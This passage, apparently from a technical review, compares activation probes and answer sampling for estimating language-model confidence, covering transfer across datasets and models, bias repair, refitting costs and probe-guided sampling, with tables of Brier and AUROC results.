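Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well within a domain, especially in mathematics, and unreliably between domains. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for its distilled probes. But the Olmo-3-7B probe trained on SimpleQA did worse than random guessing on TriviaQA, although both consist of factual questions. A difference in average accuracy between question sets seems to matter at least as much as a difference in subject.

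A transferred probe doesn't always repeat its old average. The gpt-oss-20b probe trained on TriviaQA would have scored 0.121 on GSM8K if it had reported its old average of 65% for every question. It actually scored 0.0273, so it must have reported much higher confidence on most of them. This doesn't show that its confidence was lower on the questions the model got wrong, because reporting the model's true average accuracy on GSM8K for every question would also score about 0.027.

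Sampling never failed this badly. With ten answers, the worst Brier score for response consistency across the 21 pairings of model and dataset was 0.225, for Olmo-3-7B on GPQA. So a developer who doesn't know what questions to expect may reasonably prefer sampling, even if a well-matched probe would be more accurate.

### Training on a mixture

Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. On each dataset, the mixed probe stayed within 0.005 of the specialized probe, trained on that dataset alone, or beat it. For Olmo-3-7B, the mixed probe scored 0.115 on TriviaQA, against 0.110 for the specialized probe and 0.292 for the one trained only on GSM8K. Always guessing the TriviaQA average scores 0.191, so the mixed probe did more than recognize the dataset and report its average. One probe can therefore serve both kinds of question without the system sorting them first.

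The benefit for other datasets varied, even within a domain. The table shows the mixed probe's Brier score, with the better of the two single-dataset probes' scores in brackets.

| Mixed probe (better single probe) | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.040 (0.040) | 0.061 (0.059) | 0.071 (0.089) |
| MATH-500 | 0.055 (0.050) | 0.138 (0.068) | 0.055 (0.028) |
| AIME | 0.113 (0.132) | 0.095 (0.108) | 0.118 (0.125) |
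| MMLU | 0.130 (0.114) | 0.142 (0.112) | 0.082 (0.107) |
| GPQA | 0.114 (0.123) | 0.168 (0.137) | 0.126 (0.151) |

Mixing helped every model on AIME and none on MATH-500, though both are sets of mathematics problems. On the general exams, MMLU and GPQA, it helped gpt-oss-20b and hurt Qwen3-8B. A mixture is therefore safest when it covers the kinds of question the developer already expects.

### Features and classifiers that transfer

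Probe studies often differ in inputs, classifiers, prompts and grading all at once, so it is hard to tell why one probe transfers better than another. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time. They computed 19 sets of features from each answer, using five models and seven datasets in three formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice). For most features, 128 to 256 labels gave useful performance on the training dataset.

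The table shows AUROC for five of the feature sets. The first column of results averages over all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B. The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the question compared with the text generated so far. "Internal variance" consists of only three numbers, two that measure how much the activations vary between layers and one that measures token entropy.

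| AUROC (Srey and colleagues) | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Activations averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Activations of the last layer and token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Activations of all layers joined | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.611 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio was among the best features within a format but close to useless in a new one. Internal variance was weaker within a format but performed almost as well in a new one. A probe with only three weights to fit has little capacity to memorize which topics are hard. The choice of layers mattered less. Averaging the layers transferred slightly better than using the last layer or joining them all, so the earlier case for joining layers is weaker when the questions are likely to change.

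A probe with few inputs can still transfer poorly. One that used only token entropy had an AUROC of 0.42 in new formats, which is below chance, so the sign of its single weight must often have been wrong. Small neural networks got better results than linear probes from some of the weak features on the training dataset, but they generally transferred worse. For Gemma-3-12B, the broad pattern was the same but the ranking of the features changed considerably, so internal variance isn't a safe default for every model.

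A neural-network probe can still transfer well between similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. The probe beat every baseline in both directions without retraining.

### Probes and sampling on unfamiliar questions

Srey and colleagues also compared probes with sampling on long answers, which they split into single claims. They trained linear probes on 256 labelled claims from short biographies and tested them on eight other sets, covering subjects such as cities, films and inventions. They sampled five answers to compute semantic entropy.

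| AUROC (Srey and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies, probe with 256 labels | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.661 |
| Original biographies, semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.726 | 0.692 |
| Other sets, same probe | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Other sets, semantic entropy | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Other sets, internal-variance probe trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
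| Other sets, token entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the probe did better than five samples on the biographies and worse on the other subjects, so the same probe's equivalent sample count fell from more than five to fewer than five. A break-even number calculated from the biographies would therefore be too low for the other subjects.

The internal-variance probe in the table was trained on about 7,000 labelled examples from the seven short-answer datasets and none from long answers. It beat semantic entropy for two of the three models, with only the compute needed for a single answer. But token entropy, which needs no labels, did at least as well as the probe for all three. A probe trained on old labels is worth keeping for new questions only if it beats token entropy on them.

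### Repairing the average with a few labels

When questions become harder or easier but the probe still ranks them well, the developer only has to change the probe's bias. Let z be the probe's total for a question before the logistic function σ. The developer adds the same number δ to every z, choosing δ so that the average of σ(z + δ) over a sample of new questions equals the model's accuracy on that sample. Like the earlier correction for weighted classes, this leaves the ranking of questions unchanged. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses this correction for models that handle images and text.

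The gpt-oss-20b probe trained on SimpleQA shows how much this can help. If it gives every GSM8K question a confidence of about 0.04, its z is −3.2. The right average is 0.96, a z of 3.1, so δ is 6.3. The Brier score would fall from 0.85 to about 0.03. This is as good as the score of the probe trained on GSM8K, but only because neither probe does much better than guessing the average.

The correction needs few labels because it estimates a single number. If the true accuracy is a, estimating it from n graded answers adds about a(1 − a)/n to the Brier score, or at most 0.005 for 50 answers. The graded answers must come from a random sample of the new questions, because grading only the answers that users complain about would make the estimated accuracy far too low.

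Evidence from another task suggests that this repair often removes most of the added error but sometimes leaves much of it. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) moved classifiers that detect emotions in text between datasets, and measured how much higher their Brier scores were than those of classifiers trained on the new data. The average excess was 0.112. Fitting a new bias on labels from the new dataset cut it to 0.031, and fitting a slope as well cut it only slightly further, to 0.029. For one pair of datasets, a new bias reduced the excess from 0.172 to 0.008, but for another it fell only from 0.191 to 0.081. A method for estimating the new averages without labels made the overall result slightly worse.

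### When the direction is wrong

A new bias can't help if the weights point in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with two clouds of activations, AUROC depends on the angle between w and the line joining the clouds' centres, and that line may be different for new questions. With centres 1.5 standard deviations apart, AUROC is 0.86 at 0°, 0.82 at 30°, 0.70 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°. Past 90°, the probe gives higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A moderate change of direction therefore lowers AUROC only slightly, but a large one makes the probe useless at any threshold. In the experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the trivia probes that stayed near chance on GSM8K failed in this way.

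A developer can distinguish the two faults by grading about 100 new answers and computing the average confidence and the AUROC. If the average is wrong but the AUROC is close to its old value, a new bias is enough. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the probe needs new weights. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the 95% margin on the AUROC of a probe with no signal is about ±0.11, which is small enough to tell 0.5 from 0.8. If only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, the margin is about ±0.19, and the developer may need to grade more.

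Even then, the old weights can be a useful starting point. Ordinary regularization pulls the weights toward zero, but a developer can pull them toward their old values instead and use a few new labels only to correct the difference. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) tested a similar kind of reuse in networks that decode a model's hidden reasoning steps. A trained network adapted to a new type of question outperformed a small network trained from scratch at every number of labels tested, from 100 to 10,000. That task isn't confidence estimation, so the size of the benefit may differ.

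### Replacing the model

Developers often replace a model with a version trained further from the same base, and a probe can still work well on the new version without retraining. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's reasoning traces. On the original test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating harmful from safe requests had turned by 17° to 35°.

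Training a new probe on each successor model would have raised AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.033 over the transferred probe, and would have required a complete set of new activations and another fit. Changing the questions reduced performance far more than changing the model. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in the original test set caught only 19% to 34% of those in a second test set.

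Confidence probes are harder to reuse on a new model than probes for harmful requests, because a new model gets different questions right, while a request is equally harmful whichever model receives it. If the new model has learned chemistry in training, the old labels for chemistry questions are wrong, even if the activations have hardly changed. The developer has to collect the new model's answers to check the probe, and may also need to set a new bias if the new model is more accurate.

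How well a probe works after a model changes may also depend on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read tokens within the text transferred between the two versions with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes often worked less well after post-training, even when they were trained and tested on the same version. This may matter for confidence probes, many of which read the last token of the prompt.

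An unrelated model has activations of a different length and meaning, so the old weights don't even fit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a way to translate them. Both models read the same ordinary text, and a linear regression learns to predict the old model's activations from the new model's:

h_old ≈ M h_new + c.

Substituting this into the old probe gives weights of Mᵀw for the new model, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. Fitting M takes computing time but no graded answers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies the same idea to a probe that detects wrong answers on TriviaQA. Translation doesn't always work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two small models. The probes did reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those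 about programming code and language identification, until they were retrained.

Another option is to keep the probe on a small, fixed model that reads the main model's answers. The probe can then stay in use when the main model is replaced, but every answer needs one extra reading. When Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues' internal-variance probe had an average AUROC of 0.687 on the unfamiliar sets, compared with 0.681 using the larger model's own activations. For claims written by Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 0.629 and 0.591, respectively. But AUROC was only 0.643 when Gemma-3-12B read Qwen3-8B's claims, so the choice of reader matters.

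### Break-even with refitting

A probe that needs refitting has to repay its labels within each period of use. If the developer refits it every R questions, the average saving per question is

sc − L(kc + g)/R,

with the same symbols as in the break-even formula: s answers saved per question, at a cost of c each, and L labelled questions, each with k answers and a grading cost of g. The saving is positive only if R exceeds the break-even number.

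Consider a service that handles 2,000 questions a month with a reasoning model. As before, a reasoning trace costs $0.005 and a grade from an ordinary reader costs $0.50. Sampling ten extra traces for every question would cost $1,200 a year. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples costs $505 and breaks even after 10,100 questions, or about five months. Suppose the questions change every three months, or every 6,000 questions.

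| Plan for the year | Answers graded | Cost | Saving over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit once and never check | 1,000 | $505 | $695 |
| Fit once, then grade 100 answers at each change to check the probe and correct its bias | 1,300 | $657 | $543 |
| Fit once, then adjust the weights with 200 new labels at each change | 1,600 | $808 | $392 |
| Fit a new probe with 1,000 labels each quarter | 4,000 | $2,020 | −$820 |

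Checking and correcting the bias uses up about a fifth of the saving, while fitting a new probe each quarter costs more than sampling. The first plan is the cheapest, but the developer wouldn't know if the probe had stopped working. Sampling may need checks as well. If the service grades 100 answers each quarter to keep its threshold up to date, sampling costs $200 more, which adds $200 to the saving from each plan. Replacing the probe quarterly would still cost $620 more than sampling.

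When labels take more compute to produce, frequent refitting is impractical even at high volumes. At 10,000 questions a day, a probe takes slightly over a week to save the compute used to generate the 747,300 answers in the earlier example, so a service that rebuilt those labels every week would use less compute by sampling.

Replacing the model can take less grading than changing the questions, because the developer can reuse the old questions. If there is an answer key, the developer pays only for new answers. Otherwise, an old grade still applies when the new model gives the same answer as the old one. If the answers match on 800 of 1,000 questions and a program can identify the matches, the new labels cost $105 instead of $505: $5 for the traces and $100 for grading the other 200 answers. The probe then breaks even after 2,100 questions, or about a month.

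## Using a probe and sampling together

A developer can also use a probe together with sampling, rather than in place of it as in the earlier comparisons. Computing both scores for every question and merging them may give a better estimate, but it saves no samples. Using the probe's score to choose which questions to sample avoids most of the sampling but may reduce accuracy.

### Errors that don't vary

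Disagreement between samples measures how much a model's answers vary. A correctness probe learns from graded answers, so it can also flag answers that are consistent but wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on FinQA, a set of questions analysts wrote about company filings. Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters each gave a greedy answer to about 6,100 questions. Each model then gave eight sampled answers to every question it had got wrong and to 1,500 it had got right.

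After adjustment for this uneven selection, the greedy answer was still wrong 15 to 23% of the time when all eight samples agreed with it, depending on the model. Response consistency can't rank the answers in this group, because it is 1.0 for all of them. On these answers, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the better of token probability and P(True). Some of the probes' performance may come from surface features of the text, since a probe on a randomly initialized network reached an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot test over all answers.

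The rank correlation between the probe's score and response consistency was only 0.28 to 0.48. Phillips and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between semantic entropy and a correctness probe on TriviaQA. When two useful scores are moderately correlated, combining them can cancel some of the errors they don't share.

### Combined scores for selective answering

A selective system shows an answer only when its risk score is low enough. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, from showing only the answer with the lowest risk score to showing every answer.

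The four answers from the first section have confidence 0.9 (right), 0.7 (wrong), 0.6 (right) and 0.2 (wrong). As the system shows one, two, three and four of them, the risk is 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, an average of 0.33. A perfect ranking would average 0.21, because some risk is unavoidable at full coverage. The difference, 0.125, is the excess area under the curve, and lower is better. Errors near the top of the ranking add the most, since they count at almost every level of coverage.

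Phillips and colleagues used this measure to test combined scores for four models on trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and open-ended medical exam questions (MedicalQA). They split each dataset's 1,000 questions into 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. They computed semantic entropy from ten samples, trained a linear probe on activations from before the answer, and combined the two scores with a logistic regression.

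| Questions and model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | Excess area, entropy | Excess area, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.170 | 0.138 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
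| BioASQ, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.163 | 0.184 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3-4B | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| BioASQ, Gemma-3-4B | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| BioASQ, Ministral-8B | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 | 0.132 | 0.114 |
| MedicalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.210 | 0.236 |
| MedicalQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| MedicalQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.208 | 0.144 |
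| MedicalQA, Ministral-8B | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 | 0.161 | 0.271 |

The paper concludes that combining generally helps, which is true on average for token probability and for probes trained on semantic entropy, but the evidence for sampled entropy is mixed. Adding the probe to sampled entropy reduced the excess area in seven of the twelve pairings and increased it in the other five. AUROC rose in only five of the twelve. Combining helped Qwen3-4B on all three datasets, most clearly on TriviaQA, where many of its errors had zero entropy. Combining hurt Llama-3.2-3B on all three datasets. With 150 test questions, most differences are within the margin of error, though the loss for Ministral-8B on MedicalQA is large.

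A regression with two inputs can give a poor input almost no weight, so combining the probe with entropy shouldn't do much worse than using entropy alone. The problem is probably in how the regression was trained. Phillips and colleagues fitted it on the same 700 questions they used to train the probe, and the probe looks far more accurate on those questions than on new ones. The regression therefore gives the probe too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. A developer can avoid it by fitting the regression on cross-validated probe scores.

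Li and colleagues took this precaution when they added activations to a baseline that already included agreement between samples, token probabilities and the text itself. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the activations raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response. In a second task, spotting invented catalogue identifiers, the baseline already scored 0.97 or higher and the activations added at most 0.004. Removing the token probabilities and sampling statistics made the combined score worse on both tasks, so the activations hadn't made them redundant.

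A probe is less useful for choosing among samples. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), picking the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common answer. The probe was good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question was only about 0.65.

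### Sampling only the uncertain middle

A two-stage scheme uses the probe to save samples. The probe scores every question, and the system accepts answers with high confidence, say above 0.9, and withholds those with low confidence, say below 0.3. It samples only the questions in between. If a share f of questions goes on to sampling and each gets k extra answers, the average extra cost per question is

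cost of the probe + f × k answers.

If 20% of questions are sent on for ten samples each, the scheme adds an average of two answers per question, since the probe itself takes negligible compute. For a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per answer, that is 10,000 extra tokens per question, compared with 50,000 when every question is sampled ten times. The scheme saves eight answers per question, whereas a probe alone would save ten. If each of 1,000 labels requires one generated answer, the savings therefore offset the labelling compute after 125 questions instead of 100.

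The same compute could generate two extra answers to every question, so that is the right baseline. It is hard to beat, because some of the sampling methods described earlier work well with two extra answers. The scheme is worth building only if taking ten samples on the uncertain questions improves decisions more than taking two on every question.

The scheme's main weakness is that it never uses sampling to check wrong answers that the probe scores highly. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 questions score above 0.9 and the model gets 5% of those wrong. Users then see 25 unchecked wrong answers. If ten of these would vary between samples, catching them would take 5,000 extra answers (ten for each of the 500 questions), or 500 for each error caught. Sampling would miss the other 15 because the model repeats the same wrong answer. The system also withholds some right answers that have low probe scores,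 without checking them.

Distribution shift makes this worse. The gpt-oss-20b probe that Yang and colleagues trained on school mathematics did so badly on SimpleQA that it must have assigned near-total confidence to most answers, though the model gets nearly all of them wrong. A two-stage system would have accepted almost all the wrong answers without sampling. One precaution is to also sample answers to a random 2% of the questions outside the middle band. That adds only 0.16 answers per question in the example, and frequent disagreement among those answers would suggest that the probe no longer works.

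Wang tested a related scheme for human review that needs no sampling. Reviewers spend part of their time on answers with low token probability or P(True), and the rest on answers the probe ranks as risky. When reviewers could check 20% of all answers, this scheme caught 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than ranking by the probe alone, a difference within the margin of error. For Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 16% of the unanimous errors, compared with 26% for the probe alone, because reviewers spent most of their time on visibly uncertain answers.

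### Tests of probe-guided sampling

Most direct tests of probe-guided sampling measure the accuracy of the final answer, not the quality of a confidence estimate. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell the easiest problems in a mathematics dataset from the hardest. They used the dataset's difficulty ratings as labels, so the model didn't have to generate any answers for training. Preparing the probe for Qwen2.5-7B took 145 seconds.

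The model generates a single answer to a problem that the probe rates as easier than average. For harder problems, it generates answers in batches of up to five until more than half agree. The table compares this method with always drawing 40 samples and with an adaptive method that doesn't use a probe and stops once 95% of the answers agree.

| MATH-500 | Accuracy, 40 samples | Adaptive, no probe: samples | Accuracy | Probe-guided: samples | Accuracy |
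|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 15.0 | 61.8% | 9.7 | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 11.3 | 66.8% | 6.7 | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.6% | 10.6 | 67.6% | 5.2 | 70.0% |

The probe-guided method used 35 to 51% fewer samples than the adaptive one, with no clear loss of accuracy. But it also stopped at a much lower level of agreement (50%), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the probe. An adaptive method without a probe might save many of the same samples if it also stopped at 50% agreement.

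The second stage can be longer reasoning instead of sampling. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer directly and then reason at length only if a probe predicted, before or after the direct answer, that it was wrong. They first fine-tuned the model to make its activations more informative, so their method involves more than adding a probe to a fixed model. Averaged over three multiple-choice tests, the system was 81.0% accurate and took 28 seconds per question. Reasoning on every question gave 81.8% in 64 seconds, and a majority vote over three direct answers gave 76.6% in 23 seconds. On these tests, reasoning on selected questions was a better use of time than sampling direct answers to every question.

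A probe can also be used to choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues routed each mathematics problem to a model using probes, then took a vote over five samples from that model. On MATH, the system matched the accuracy of the strongest model at about 70% lower cost.

### Dividing a fixed number of samples

A developer with a fixed budget can also vary the number of samples by degrees. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, worked out how to do this when a question counts as solved if any sample is right. If each sample is right with probability p, and the question already has k samples, one more raises the chance of solving it by

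p(1 − p)^k.

The software gives each new sample to the question where this gain is largest. For three questions with p = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 and a budget of six samples, an even split solves 1.52 questions on average. This greedy rule gives two samples to the first question, four to the second and none to the third, and solves 1.75 on average.

This requires a way to recognize a right answer, such as running tests on a program. Without one, the system has to choose among the samples, and more samples may only make a common wrong answer look more certain.

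Yang and colleagues applied the rule to two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and AIME, using confidence estimates in place of p. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, their linear probe beat an even split at every budget they tested, and verbalized confidence did about as well as the probe. On AIME, verbalized confidence did better than the probe for that model, consistent with its better Brier score (0.058 against 0.097). Across the three models, both estimates often beat an even split.

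Verbalized confidence takes about as much compute as one answer. On a budget of four samples per question, asking for it before sampling would use a quarter of the budget, while the probe leaves almost all of it for answers.

Small errors in p can waste many samples when many questions are impossible for the model. Damani and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, where 5% were impossible, their method matched an even split with 25 to 50% fewer samples at budgets of eight or more. On programming problems, where about half were impossible, the greedy rule did worse than an even split at high budgets. If the probe assigns an impossible problem p = 0.01, the predicted gain from another sample stays close to 0.01 over many samples. The predicted gain for a problem with p = 0.3 falls below that after ten samples, and the rule then starts sampling the impossible problem.

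They fixed this by sorting held-out problems into groups by predicted difficulty and setting a sample budget for each group based on the model's actual success rate. Impossible problems then shared a group with other very hard ones and got few samples. This version always beat an even split on the programming problems. Because the budgets are set in advance, the system can handle questions one at a time, but the budgets may be wrong if the mix of questions changes.
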